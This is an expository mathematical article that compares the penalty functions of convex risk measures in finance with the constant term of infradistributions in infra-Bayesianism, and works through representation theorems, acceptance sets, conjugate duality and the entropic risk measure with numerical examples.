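# Penalty functions of convex risk measures and the constant term of infradistributions

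## What are convex risk measures and infradistributions?

A convex risk measure is a rule from mathematical finance that determines how much capital a bank or fund must hold against a position with an uncertain outcome. An infradistribution replaces a probability distribution when an agent has no grounds for choosing a single one. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (who posts as Diffractor) began publishing in 2020.

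Convex risk measures come from finance and infradistributions from infra-Bayesianism, but they have much the same form. Each assigns one number to an uncertain payoff by taking a worst case over many measures, each of which has a number attached. In a convex risk measure, the attached number is a penalty, which is large for a probability model that deserves little credence. In an infradistribution, it is a constant, which originally represented the value an agent collects in situations it is no longer in. Whether the penalty and the constant are mathematically equivalent depends on conditions that the two theories do not fully share.

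### Capital requirements

Take a set of states of the world, of which exactly one will turn out to be actual. A payoff f is a bounded function that gives the gain f(x), in money, in each state x, with losses counted as negative gains. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, describe the risk ρ(f) as the smallest amount of capital that makes the position acceptable, for example to a supervising agency. If A is the set of payoffs that the agency accepts, then

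ρ(f) = inf { m : f + m ∈ A }.

A negative ρ(f) means that the owner could take money out and still pass.

Three axioms turn such a rule into a convex risk measure. Monotonicity requires ρ(f) ≤ ρ(g) whenever f ≥ g in every state: a position that never pays less than another needs no more capital. Cash additivity requires ρ(f + c) = ρ(f) − c for every constant c, so that 100 euros in the safe reduce the capital still to be found by exactly 100 euros. (The amounts here are already discounted for interest.) Convexity requires

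ρ(tf + (1 − t)g) ≤ tρ(f) + (1 − t)ρ(g) for every t between 0 and 1.

Convexity means that splitting a holding between two positions never requires more capital than the average of the two positions' capital requirements, weighted by the split. Foellmer and Weber, in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures*, describe this as the condition that diversification should not be penalized.

Value at Risk, which is widely used in practice, does not meet this demand. At the 5% level, it accepts a position if the probability of ending below zero is at most 5%. Suppose a loan gains 2 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 with probability 0.04. The loan is accepted, and its owner could withdraw 2 without changing that. Now put half the money into each of two such loans that default independently. The probability of at least one default is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which exceeds 5%, and a single default leaves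 the owner with a loss of 49. The diversified position therefore needs capital of 49, although each loan alone needed none. The size of the rare loss also doesn't affect whether a single loan is accepted, so each loan would still pass if it could lose 10,000 instead of 100.

### From coherent to convex

The axiomatic theory began with a narrower class, coherent risk measures. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defined these by four properties: monotonicity, cash additivity, subadditivity (ρ(f + g) ≤ ρ(f) + ρ(g)), and positive homogeneity (ρ(tf) = tρ(f) for every t ≥ 0). Given positive homogeneity, subadditivity is equivalent to convexity. The paper then checked existing methods against the four properties, including the margin rules of American regulators and quantile methods such as Value at Risk. For a coherent measure, the capital requirement is typically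 the largest expected loss E_Q[−f] over some set of probability measures Q.

Positive homogeneity is the doubtful axiom, since it makes a position a thousand times as large exactly a thousand times as risky. Föllmer and Schied (2002), in *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints*, objected that risk may grow faster than size, for instance because a very large holding is hard to sell. They gave up homogeneity, kept convexity, and extended the representation accordingly:

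ρ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−f] − α(Q) }.

Here the penalty function α assigns each probability measure a number, which is subtracted from the expected loss under that measure before the measures are compared. A coherent risk measure is the special case in which α takes only the values 0 and ∞, so each probability measure is either included without penalty or excluded.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2002), in *Putting order in risk measures*, also gave axioms for convex risk measures and derived the representation from duality theory. Föllmer and Knispel credit both pairs and David Heath with introducing the idea independently. As a second motive for it, they note that if a regulator lets a firm hedge its position by trading under convex constraints, a coherent measure of the original risk may become only convex.

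Parts of the theory are older than its use in finance. Peter Huber's book on robust statistics contains the coherent axioms under the name "upper expectations" and proves the representation for finitely many scenarios. Actuaries had convex rules for setting premiums, but without the formula above. In economics, the variational preferences of Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini rank uncertain prospects by the same formula, applied to utilities instead of money.

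### The sign convention and the shape of the formula

Risk falls as payoffs rise, whereas an infra-Bayesian value rises with them. To compare the two it is easiest to flip the sign once and set h = −ρ. The functional h (a functional is a function whose input is itself a function, here a payoff) is then increasing and concave, and cash additivity becomes h(f + c) = h(f) + c, a property that the infra-Bayesian posts call C-additivity. The representation turns into

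h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) }.

The penalty is now added to the expected gain instead of subtracted from the expected loss. A heavily penalized model rarely determines the worst case, because the penalty raises its total above those of other models. With the usual normalization h(0) = 0, the penalties have infimum 0, so α takes values in [0, ∞].

The simplest functional of this type is an expectation. Suppose there are two states, bad and good, and Q gives each probability 1/2. A payoff of 0 in the bad state and 10 in the good state has expectation 5, and doubling the payoff doubles the expectation to 10. Expectation is linear, meaning that it preserves sums and constant multiples. Adding a constant to a linear functional gives an affine functional.

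The infimum of a family of affine functions is their lower envelope, and it is always concave. Suppose that a second model gives the good state only probability 1/5 and carries a penalty of 3, while the first model carries none. For a payoff of 0 in the bad state and x in the good one, the value is

g(x) = min { x/2, x/5 + 3 }.

The fair model determines the value up to x = 10, and the pessimistic model determines it beyond that point. The value is 5 at x = 10 and only 7 at x = 20, so doubling the position does not double its value. Föllmer and Schied wanted to allow this behavior. Without the penalty, g(x) would equal x/5 for all positive x, so the value would be proportional to the size of the position.

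One can also go the other way and recover the lines from the curve. For a given slope s, look for the lowest line of that slope that stays on or above g everywhere. Its intercept is

b(s) = sup over x of { g(x) − sx }.

This gives 0 for s = 1/2 and 3 for s = 1/5, which are the two penalties in the example. For s = 0.35, halfway between those slopes, it gives 1.5, and the resulting line touches the curve only at the corner x = 10. Adding that line to the family leaves g unchanged. For slopes below 1/5 or above 1/2, the supremum is infinite because no line with such a slope stays above the curve.

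Up to signs, b is a convex conjugate, also known as a Legendre–Fenchel transform. The conjugate of a convex function φ is φ*(s) = sup over x of { sx − φ(x) }, and b(s) is the conjugate of −g evaluated at −s. By the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, conjugating a convex function twice returns the original function under a mild continuity condition. Both representation theorems are applications of this result, with payoffs as x and measures as the slope s. In the financial case, the supremum gives the minimal penalty function, the smallest one that represents h.

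### Hypotheses that leave out the true environment

Infra-Bayesianism arrives at the same kind of formula from a problem in learning. A Bayesian agent assigns prior probabilities to a list of hypotheses about its environment and updates on what it observes. The standard guarantees assume that the true environment is on the list, which learning theorists call realizability. Diffractor and Vanessa point out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that this assumption fails whenever the environment is computationally more complex than the learning algorithm. It must fail when the environment is the entire world, which contains the agent itself and possibly other, more complex agents.

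Their remedy is to let a hypothesis describe only some properties of the environment. For example, every other bit in an endless sequence might be 0, while the agent has no idea how the rest are generated. The matching hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences with that property. The agent assigns no probabilities to the members of this set. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Foellmer and Weber use the same term for a regulator who has no trustworthy probabilities, so the two fields have a motivation in common as well as a formula. The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the true environment belongs to the set, the agent will on average get at least that much.

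Readers of the posts objected that a worst case can be arbitrarily bad. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, they argued, but nobody plans on that basis. Kosoy replied that the worst case applies only within each hypothesis. The agent still has an ordinary prior over hypotheses, and one of them may well set a low upper bound on the probability of a stroke.

### Why each measure carries a constant

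Sets of probability distributions would be enough if the agent never had to learn. Suppose the agent makes an observation to which one distribution in the set gave probability 0.5 and another gave 0.01. Rescaling both to total probability 1 would lose the information that the first gave the observation fifty times the probability. Kosoy and Appel therefore keep the part of each distribution that is consistent with the observation, without rescaling it. Each resulting measure has the form m = λμ, where μ is a probability measure and λ is the total mass of m.

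Mass alone does not make the agent stick to its own best plan. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward that depends on which of two environments it is in. In the environment COPY it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS it gets 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails; if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the expected rewards are these:

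| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The better plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. Suppose it lands heads, and the agent considers only the rewards it can still get. Saying "heads" gives a reward of 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" gives 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The two answers seem equally good to the agent, so it no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

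The agent keeps to its plan if it also counts the reward each environment would have given had the coin landed the other way. Saying "tails" on tails contributes 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With these amounts included, "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss, so the agent still chooses "tails".

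The remembered amount is the constant term b. A pair (m, b), with m a non-negative measure and b ≥ 0, is an affine measure, or a-measure, and it values a payoff f at m(f) + b, where m(f) is the integral of f under m. An infradistribution is a closed, convex set of affine measures, made as large as possible without changing any worst case (the posts call this upper completeness). Its functional is

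h(f) = inf over (m, b) of { m(f) + b },

with the normalization h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. In the first version the payoffs were continuous functions with values between 0 and 1. Vanessa and Diffractor went beyond that range, and to a wider class of spaces, in *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, in December 2020. The notation of the early posts has since gone out of date, and their authors now send newcomers to Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*.

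Like its financial counterpart, this h is increasing and concave, and is a lower envelope of affine functionals. However, it need not be cash-additive, because the masses may differ from 1. Kosoy gave an example with two outcomes, 0 and 1, and a set generated by two measures, one with mass 3 on outcome 0 and the other with mass 1 on outcome 1. Both constants are zero, so the functional is h(f) = min { 3f(0), f(1) }. It satisfies both normalization conditions. A payoff of 0 on the first outcome and 0.8 on the second has value 0. Adding 0.1 to the payoff in both outcomes raises the value to 0.3, whereas a cash-additive functional would give 0.1.

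In 2020, Kosoy and Appel wrote that the first three theorems of their basic theory, which prepare the duality between sets and functionals, were fairly elementary and had probably been proved in greater generality elsewhere. They had come across imprecise probability and Shige Peng's work on nonlinear expectations only after developing their own version. They did regard two parts of their work as new, namely the extra data attached to the probability distributions, which makes consistent updating possible, and the connection with reinforcement learning.

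In the comments on the introduction, one reader doubted that risk aversion was a sufficient reason for worst-case reasoning. Kosoy answered that infradistributions amount to concave expectation functionals, which seemed a fairly general way to add risk aversion to decision theory. In the two-outcome example, which comes from this exchange, someone with half a dollar may bet any part of it at even odds. If the infradistribution is crisp, meaning that it is a set of probability measures, and utility is linear in money, it is always optimal to bet everything or nothing. Under the functional min { 3f(0), f(1) }, a bet of y on outcome 1 has the value min { 3(1/2 − y), 1/2 + y }, which is highest at y = 1/4, so the bettor stakes half the money, as a cautious person might.

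The reader then asked whether such a set describes reality or merely rationalizes the bettor's behavior. Kosoy answered that a crisp infradistribution is a claim about the world, that the true distribution lies in the set, and that a more general one gives a guarantee whose size varies with the true distribution. Penalties can be read the same way. Since h(f) ≤ E_Q[f] + α(Q), if Q is the true distribution, the expected payoff can fall short of the stated value h(f) by at most the penalty α(Q).

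### Spaces, limits and additivity

The examples so far have had two states, where all reasonable notions of continuity agree. With infinitely many states they no longer all agree, and much of the technical difference between the two theories arises in this case.

A metric space is compact if every sequence of its points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. The interval from 0 to 1 is compact, and so is the space of infinite bit sequences, which can encode everything an agent will ever observe. The real line is not compact, because the sequence 1, 2, 3, … has no convergent subsequence, but it is a Polish space. A Polish space has a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a metric in which every sequence converges if its terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another. Every compact metric space is Polish, but the space of rational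 numbers is not.

A sequence of probability measures Q₁, Q₂, … converges weakly to Q if the expectation of every bounded continuous payoff under Qₙ converges to its expectation under Q. For example, the point masses at 0.9, 0.99, 0.999, … converge weakly to the point mass at 1, although each of them gives probability 0 to the point 1. On a compact space, every sequence of probability measures has a weakly convergent subsequence. On the real line, the point masses at 1, 2, 3, … have no such subsequence, because their mass moves off to infinity.

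We can keep some of that runaway mass by weakening the definition of a probability measure. An ordinary probability measure is countably additive, meaning that the probability of a union of countably many disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities. A finitely additive one only has to satisfy this for finitely many events. On the positive integers, there is a finitely additive Q that gives every payoff f with a limit f(∞) the value f(∞). Q assigns probability 0 to each integer and probability 1 to the set of all integers in this space. Let f_k pay 1 on the integers up to k and 0 afterwards. As k grows, these payoffs rise towards the constant payoff 1, yet each of them has value 0 under Q.

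For bounded measurable payoffs on an arbitrary space, Föllmer and Knispel give a representation that holds for every convex risk measure, but its worst case ranges over finitely additive set functions. Countably additive probability measures are enough if h is also continuous from below, which means that whenever payoffs increase pointwise to f, their values increase to h(f). The expectation under the finitely additive Q above does not have this property. If ρ ignores what happens on events that have probability 0 under a reference probability measure fixed in advance, the weaker Fatou property can replace continuity from below. Kosoy and Appel started from continuous payoffs on a compact space, where the Riesz representation theorem identifies every increasing linear functional with a countably additive measure, so they needed a separate condition only when they moved beyond compact spaces.

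## How does a penalty function represent a convex risk measure?

On a finite state space these questions of continuity do not arise, and the representation theorem follows from elementary geometry. With n states, a payoff f is a list of n numbers, hence a point in n-dimensional space, and a probability measure Q is a list of n non-negative weights that sum to 1. Föllmer and Schied proved that on such a space ρ is a convex risk measure if and only if there is a penalty function α with

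ρ(f) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−f] − α(Q) }

for every payoff f. In terms of h = −ρ, this reads

h(f) = inf over Q of { E_Q[f] + α(Q) }.

For a fixed Q, the expression E_Q[f] + α(Q) is affine in f, never falls when f rises, and increases by c when a constant c is added to f. The pointwise infimum of such expressions is therefore increasing, concave and cash-additive. The converse is harder, because one must construct the penalties from a functional that satisfies these axioms. Föllmer and Schied obtain them from the set of payoffs that need no capital.

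### The acceptance set

The acceptance set A consists of all payoffs f with ρ(f) ≤ 0, or equivalently h(f) ≥ 0. Cash additivity lets us recover h from A, because f − m belongs to A exactly when h(f) − m ≥ 0. So h(f) is the largest amount of cash the owner can withdraw from f and still hold an acceptable position.

Since h is increasing, A contains every payoff that is at least as large, in every state, as some member of A. Since h is concave, A is convex. Cash additivity also gives the converse, that a convex A makes h concave. For any f and g, the payoffs f − h(f) and g − h(g) both have value 0 and so belong to A. If A is convex, their mixture with weights t and 1 − t belongs to A too, and this means

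h(tf + (1 − t)g) ≥ t h(f) + (1 − t) h(g).

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2010), in *On the penalty function and on continuity properties of risk measures*, use this argument to show that a weaker diversification axiom can replace convexity. Quasiconvexity requires only that the risk of a mixture not exceed the larger of the two risks, but together with cash additivity it implies convexity. Value at Risk fails even quasiconvexity, because its acceptance set at the 5% level contains each of the two loans described earlier but not their half-and-half mixture.

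A supervisor can also start by choosing the set of acceptable payoffs. Föllmer and Schied show that any non-empty, convex set of payoffs defines a convex risk measure if it contains every payoff larger than one of its members and there is a limit to the sure losses it contains. The resulting measure may accept slightly more than the supervisor did. For example, if the supervisor accepts only payoffs that are strictly positive in every state, h(f) is the smallest value of f, and its acceptance set also includes nonnegative payoffs that are zero in some states.

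The earlier example with two models shows what an acceptance set looks like. The fair model gives each of the two states probability 1/2 and carries no penalty, and the pessimistic model gives the bad state probability 4/5 and carries a penalty of 3. A payoff of x in the bad state and y in the good one is acceptable if

x + y ≥ 0 and 4x + y ≥ −15.

The condition x + y ≥ 0 requires an expectation of at least 0 under the fair model, and 4x + y ≥ −15 requires an expectation of at least −3 under the pessimistic model. Each condition restricts A to one side of a straight line, so A is a wedge with its corner at (−5, 5). The slope of each boundary line gives the probabilities of a model, and the line's distance from the origin depends on the penalty. In effect, the representation theorem states that every acceptance set is an intersection of half-spaces of this type.

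### From a hyperplane to a probability measure

Given the acceptance set A, define

α(Q) = sup over f in A of E_Q[−f].

Föllmer and Knispel describe the penalty of Q as the worst expected loss under Q among all acceptable positions. If a supervisor accepts a position that loses 3 on average under Q, the penalty of Q is at least 3, and the supervisor evidently gives Q little weight.

It remains to show that this α represents h. For any payoff f, the payoff f − h(f) is acceptable, so its expected loss under each Q, h(f) − E_Q[f], is at most α(Q). Hence h(f) is at most the infimum of E_Q[f] + α(Q) over all Q.

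Now suppose that h(f) were strictly below the infimum, and choose a number v strictly between them. Then h(f − v) = h(f) − v < 0, so f − v lies outside A. The set A is convex. It is also closed, because h is continuous: if two payoffs differ by at most d in every state, monotonicity and cash additivity imply that their values differ by at most d. A hyperplane therefore separates the point f − v from A. In other words, there are weights w₁, …, wₙ, not all zero, such that

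w·(f − v) < inf over a in A of w·a,

where w·a stands for w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ.

Monotonicity implies that no weight is negative. Adding a positive amount t to an acceptable payoff a in state i alone keeps it acceptable and changes w·a by twᵢ. If wᵢ were negative, a large enough t would make the sum w·a + twᵢ less than w·(f − v), which contradicts the inequality.

The weights thus have a positive sum W, and dividing each of them by W gives a probability measure Q without moving the hyperplane. This rescaling is harmless because cash additivity allows the whole proof to take place in the space of payoffs, where only the direction of w matters. Without cash additivity, A would not determine h, and one would have to separate points in a space with an extra dimension for the value, where the total mass W would matter.

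With Q in place of w, the left side of the inequality is E_Q[f] − v, and the right side is −α(Q) by definition. So v > E_Q[f] + α(Q), but we chose v below the infimum of these sums. This contradiction proves that h(f) equals the infimum.

### The smallest penalty

The same penalty has a second formula, which does not mention the acceptance set:

α(Q) = sup over all f of { h(f) − E_Q[f] }.

This is the convex conjugate of ρ, since the expression in braces equals E_Q[−f] − ρ(f). The two formulas agree because each is at least as large as the other. If f is acceptable, then h(f) ≥ 0, so h(f) − E_Q[f] is at least E_Q[−f], and the conjugate is at least the worst expected loss among acceptable payoffs. Conversely, for any payoff f, the shifted payoff f − h(f) is acceptable and has expected loss h(f) − E_Q[f], so the conjugate is at most that worst expected loss.

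Föllmer and Schied point out that the argument does not depend on the number of states. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin note that it does not even require Q to be additive. They apply it to functionals that are convex only for comonotone payoffs, meaning payoffs that never move in opposite directions from one state to another. The representation of such functionals replaces E_Q with the Choquet integral, a form of integration for set functions that need not add up over disjoint events. The argument still works because it requires only that the integral rise by c when the payoff rises by c, and the Choquet integral does.

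They also give the penalty a third form. Since adding a constant to f leaves h(f) − E_Q[f] unchanged, one can shift every payoff until its expectation under Q is zero. Then

α(Q) = sup { h(f) : E_Q[f] = 0 }.

If Q sets market prices, the payoffs with E_Q[f] = 0 are free, and the penalty of Q is the highest value that an investor with valuation h can get from one of them. An investor who values payoffs by their expectation under Q gains nothing from free payoffs, so for that investor the penalty of Q is 0. In the two-model example, let Q give the bad state probability 0.65. The payoff (−3.5, 6.5) is then free. Its expectation is 1.5 under the fair model and −1.5 under the pessimistic one. Adding the pessimistic model's penalty of 3 to −1.5 also gives 1.5, so h values the payoff at 1.5. No free payoff has a higher value under h, so the penalty of Q is 1.5.

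α is the minimal penalty function, meaning that no other penalty function that represents h is smaller at any Q. If β is a penalty function that represents h, then h(f) ≤ E_Q[f] + β(Q) for all f and Q. Subtracting E_Q[f] and taking the supremum over f gives α(Q) ≤ β(Q). Setting f = 0 in the representation shows that the smallest value of α is h(0).

### Other penalties for the same measure

The two-model example originally used a different penalty function, equal to 0 for the fair model, 3 for the pessimistic one and ∞ for all others. The minimal penalty is also finite for the models in between. Let q be the probability of the bad state. For q between 1/2 and 4/5, the worst acceptable expected loss occurs at the corner (−5, 5) of the wedge, so the minimal penalty is 5q − 5(1 − q) = 10q − 5. Outside this range, the minimal penalty is infinite, as the earlier calculation with slopes showed.

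The penalty can vary widely between the two models. A penalty function that equals 0 and 3 at the ends and ∞ outside the range represents h as long as it is at least 10q − 5 in between. An intermediate model with such a penalty is never the only worst case.

Föllmer and Schied describe a case where a penalty function larger than the minimal one is convenient. Suppose a firm must satisfy several supervisors, each with a convex risk measure ρᵢ and a penalty function αᵢ. The firm needs the largest of the amounts ρᵢ(f). If the penalties are bounded below, assigning each Q the smallest of its penalties αᵢ(Q) represents this combined requirement. The resulting penalty function is easy to write down but often not minimal. In the two-model example, if one supervisor uses only the fair model and the other uses only the pessimistic model with its allowance of 3, the result is the penalty function with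 just two finite values.

The minimal penalty is a supremum of functions that are affine in Q, so it is convex and lower semicontinuous in Q. Lower semicontinuity means that if measures Qₖ converge to Q, the penalty of Q cannot exceed the limit of their penalties. On a finite space, the minimal penalty is the only penalty for h with both properties, because any such penalty equals its double conjugate by the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, and the double conjugate is the minimal penalty. So a penalty chosen there for another reason, such as one that measures statistical distance, is minimal if it has both properties.

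### The route through conjugates

In 2002, Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin started from duality theory and did not need the acceptance set. Their definition of a convex risk measure required only convexity, lower semicontinuity and ρ(0) = 0, with monotonicity and cash additivity as additional axioms. Frittelli (2010) sets out the steps of this approach in *Lectures for the Course on Foundations of Mathematical Finance*.

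It begins with a dual pair: a space of payoffs f, and a space of linear functionals w that assign each payoff a number w(f). On a finite space both consist of lists of n numbers, and w(f) is the sum w·f. A topology on the payoffs goes with the pair, chosen so that its continuous linear functionals are exactly the functionals w in the second space. If h is concave and upper semicontinuous in this topology, which means that the set of payoffs with h(f) ≥ c is closed for every c, the Fenchel–Moreau theorem gives

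h(f) = inf over w of { w(f) + b(w) }, where b(w) = sup over f of { h(f) − w(f) }.

At this stage w may have negative weights and any total mass. The other axioms then exclude functionals by making b(w) infinite:

- If h is increasing and w(g) < 0 for some payoff g ≥ 0, consider large multiples tg. Their values are at least h(0), while w(tg) falls without limit, so b(w) = ∞.
- If h is cash-additive, adding c to a payoff changes h(f) − w(f) by c(1 − w(1)), where w(1) is the total mass of w. Unless w(1) = 1, a large positive or negative c makes the difference as large as one likes, so again b(w) = ∞.

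Only non-negative functionals of mass one remain, and on a finite space these are the expectations under probability measures. The intercept b(w) is then the minimal penalty.

The conjugate route separates the effects of the axioms more clearly. Föllmer and Schied use cash additivity from the beginning because they need it to recover h from A. For Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin, cash additivity only restricts the total mass, and a version of the formula holds without it. Kosoy's functional min { 3f(0), f(1) }, which is not cash-additive, has such a representation with masses 3 and 1. The acceptance set, however, gives each penalty a practical meaning as a tolerated loss, which the conjugate alone does not.

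The hyperplane argument requires A to be closed, and Fenchel–Moreau requires h to be upper semicontinuous. These conditions are equivalent for a cash-additive h, because the set of payoffs with h(f) ≥ c is A shifted up by c, which is closed if A is. Both conditions hold automatically on a finite space, but on an infinite space they depend on the topology and therefore on the choice of the dual pair.

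### Coherent risk measures

A coherent risk measure is positively homogeneous, so its acceptance set is a cone, meaning that if f is acceptable, so is tf for every t ≥ 0. If some acceptable f has a positive expected loss under Q, the expected loss of tf grows without bound as t increases, so α(Q) = ∞. Otherwise, the largest expected loss under Q among acceptable payoffs is 0, which the zero payoff attains, so α(Q) = 0. The minimal penalty of a coherent risk measure therefore takes only the values 0 and ∞.

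Conversely, if a penalty takes only these two values, then

h(f) = inf { E_Q[f] : α(Q) = 0 },

and multiplying f by t ≥ 0 multiplies every expectation, and hence the infimum, by t. The criterion has to refer to the minimal penalty. One can represent a coherent measure with a penalty of 0 for two models and 5 for a mixture of them, because the mixture never gives a lower expectation than both of the models. The minimal penalty of the mixture is 0. For the same reason, the measures with minimal penalty 0 form the largest set that represents h.

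Average Value at Risk, also known as Expected Shortfall, is a widely used coherent risk measure. In *Robust preferences and robust portfolio choice*, Föllmer, Schied and Weber (2007) write it with a penalty of 0 for every probability measure Q that gives each event at most 1/λ times its probability under a reference model P, and ∞ for all other probability measures. At the level λ = 5%, Q may make an event up to 20 times as likely as it is under P.

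For one of the earlier loans, the worst such Q raises the probability of default from 0.04 to 0.8. The expected payoff is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 2 = −79.6, so the loan requires capital of 79.6. For the half-and-half mixture of two independent loans, the worst Q assigns probability 0.032 to both loans defaulting, which loses 100, and 0.968 to exactly one defaulting, which loses 49. The mixture therefore requires less capital, about 50.6. Value at Risk ranked them the opposite way, requiring no capital for the single loan and 49 for the mixture.

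### The entropic risk measure

The standard example of a convex risk measure that is not coherent is the entropic one. Fix a reference model P and set

h(f) = −log E_P[exp(−f)],

with natural logarithms. This is the certainty equivalent of f for an investor with the utility function −exp(−x), that is, the sure amount that the investor likes exactly as much as f. Such an investor accepts f if its expected utility is at least −1, the utility of having nothing, so the acceptance set consists of the payoffs with E_P[exp(−f)] ≤ 1.

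Föllmer and Schied give the minimal penalty as the relative entropy of Q with respect to P,

H(Q|P) = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities of state i. The relative entropy is 0 if Q = P and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a state that P excludes.

A change of measure shows why. Let P_f be the probability measure that gives state i the probability pᵢ exp(−fᵢ) / E_P[exp(−f)], which shifts weight from the states where f is high to those where it is low. Writing qᵢ/pᵢ as the ratio of qᵢ to the probability under P_f, times the ratio of that probability to pᵢ, and taking logarithms and expectations under Q, one finds

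E_Q[f] + H(Q|P) = h(f) + H(Q|P_f).

The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = P_f, so h(f) is the minimum of the left side over Q, attained at Q = P_f. The identity also shows that relative entropy is the minimal penalty. Rearranging it gives h(f) − E_Q[f] = H(Q|P) − H(Q|P_f), and we can choose f to make P_f equal to Q, or arbitrarily close to it if Q excludes some states.

For example, if two states are equally likely, so that P = (1/2, 1/2), and the payoff f is 0 in the first and 1 in the second, then E_P[exp(−f)] = (1 + e⁻¹)/2 ≈ 0.684 and h(f) ≈ 0.380. The table below compares the reference model with some alternatives.

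| Probability of the first state | Expected payoff | Penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.020 | 0.420 |
| 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.380 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.368 | 0.468 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Moving probability to the worse state lowers the expectation steadily, but the penalty rises slowly at first and then faster. Their sum is smallest when the first state has probability 0.731.

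The penalty of 0.111 is also the value of a free bet. If the market prices payoffs with the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269, the payoff f costs 0.269. An investor who considers the states equally likely and buys f at that price ends up with −0.269 or 0.731. The certainty equivalent of this position is 0.380 − 0.269 = 0.111, and no other free bet is worth more to this investor. Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin start from this known relation between relative entropy and certainty equivalents and recover the entropic penalty from it. They add that looking only at free bets is enough here because the utility function is exponential. With other utility functions, the best gain from trading at the prices Q usually varies with the investor's wealth, so obtaining a penalty also requires maximizing over wealth.

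The example also shows how the value changes with the size of a position. For a payoff of 0 or 0.1, h is about 0.049, close to the expectation of 0.05. For a payoff of 0 or 10, h is only 0.693, while the expectation is 5. The value never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693, however large the gain in the second state, because a model in which the first state is certain has exactly this penalty.

Föllmer and colleagues include a parameter θ > 0 for the degree of risk aversion,

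h(f) = −(1/θ) log E_P[exp(−θf)],

which changes the penalty to H(Q|P)/θ. For the payoff of 0 or 1, the value is about 0.488 at θ = 0.1 and 0.137 at θ = 5. A cautious investor penalizes departures from P lightly, and the result approaches the lowest payoff as θ grows. When θ is close to 0, even a small departure is expensive, and the result approaches the expectation under P.

Föllmer and Schied treat the entropic measure as one case of a larger family. Let ℓ be an increasing convex loss function, and accept a payoff if E_P[ℓ(−f)] ≤ x₀ for some fixed limit x₀. The minimal penalty is then

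α(Q) = inf over λ > 0 of (1/λ) { x₀ + E_P[ℓ*(λ dQ/dP)] },

where ℓ* is the convex conjugate of ℓ and dQ/dP is the ratio qᵢ/pᵢ in state i. The choice ℓ(x) = eˣ with x₀ = 1 gives ℓ*(z) = z log z − z. The expression to minimize becomes 1/λ + log λ − 1 + H(Q|P), which is smallest at λ = 1, where it equals the relative entropy.

For comparison, let ℓ(x) = x²/2 for losses and 0 for gains, with x₀ = 1/2, so that a position is acceptable if its expected squared loss is at most 1. The formula gives α(Q) = √E_P[(dQ/dP)²]. This equals 1 at Q = P, because withdrawing 1 from a zero position leaves it acceptable. Subtracting 1 from the penalty restores the normalization h(0) = 0. With equally likely states, the measure (0.731, 0.269) then has a penalty of 0.102, nearly the same as its relative entropy. The measure that makes the first state certain has a penalty of 0.414, compared with a relative entropy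 of 0.693, so extreme models carry more weight under this rule.

### Infinitely many states

Most of the hyperplane proof also works for bounded payoffs on an infinite space. If two payoffs differ by at most d in every state, their values still differ by at most d, so A is closed with respect to the largest difference between payoffs. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, a separating linear functional exists, and the same arguments as before show that it is non-negative and has mass one.

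The proof now yields a different kind of measure. We can still define the probability of an event as the number that the functional assigns to a payoff of 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, but nothing in the argument makes these probabilities countably additive. As Frittelli notes, the functionals that are continuous with respect to the largest difference between payoffs correspond to finitely additive measures, so in general the proof yields only a representation by these. To obtain countably additive measures under a reference model P, Föllmer and Schied pair the payoffs with probability densities instead. The corresponding topology has fewer closed sets, so they have to assume that A is closed in it.

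## How does a set of affine measures represent an infradistribution?

Kosoy and Appel avoid such an assumption by working with continuous payoffs on a compact metric space X, where a separating hyperplane always yields a countably additive measure. In their basic theory, from August 2020, this measure may be signed, so some events can have negative mass. Its total mass need not be 1, because h need not be cash-additive.

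Their duality theorem matches sets with functionals. A set H of affine measures gives the functional

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of { m(f) + b },

and the functional gives back the set

H = { (m, b) : b ≥ sup over f of { h(f) − m(f) } }.

The inequality in the second formula holds exactly when m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every payoff f, so H consists of all pairs whose affine functional never falls below h. For each m, the supremum is the smallest b that satisfies the inequality, and any larger b also satisfies it. The same supremum defined the minimal penalty function, except that m now need not be a probability measure.

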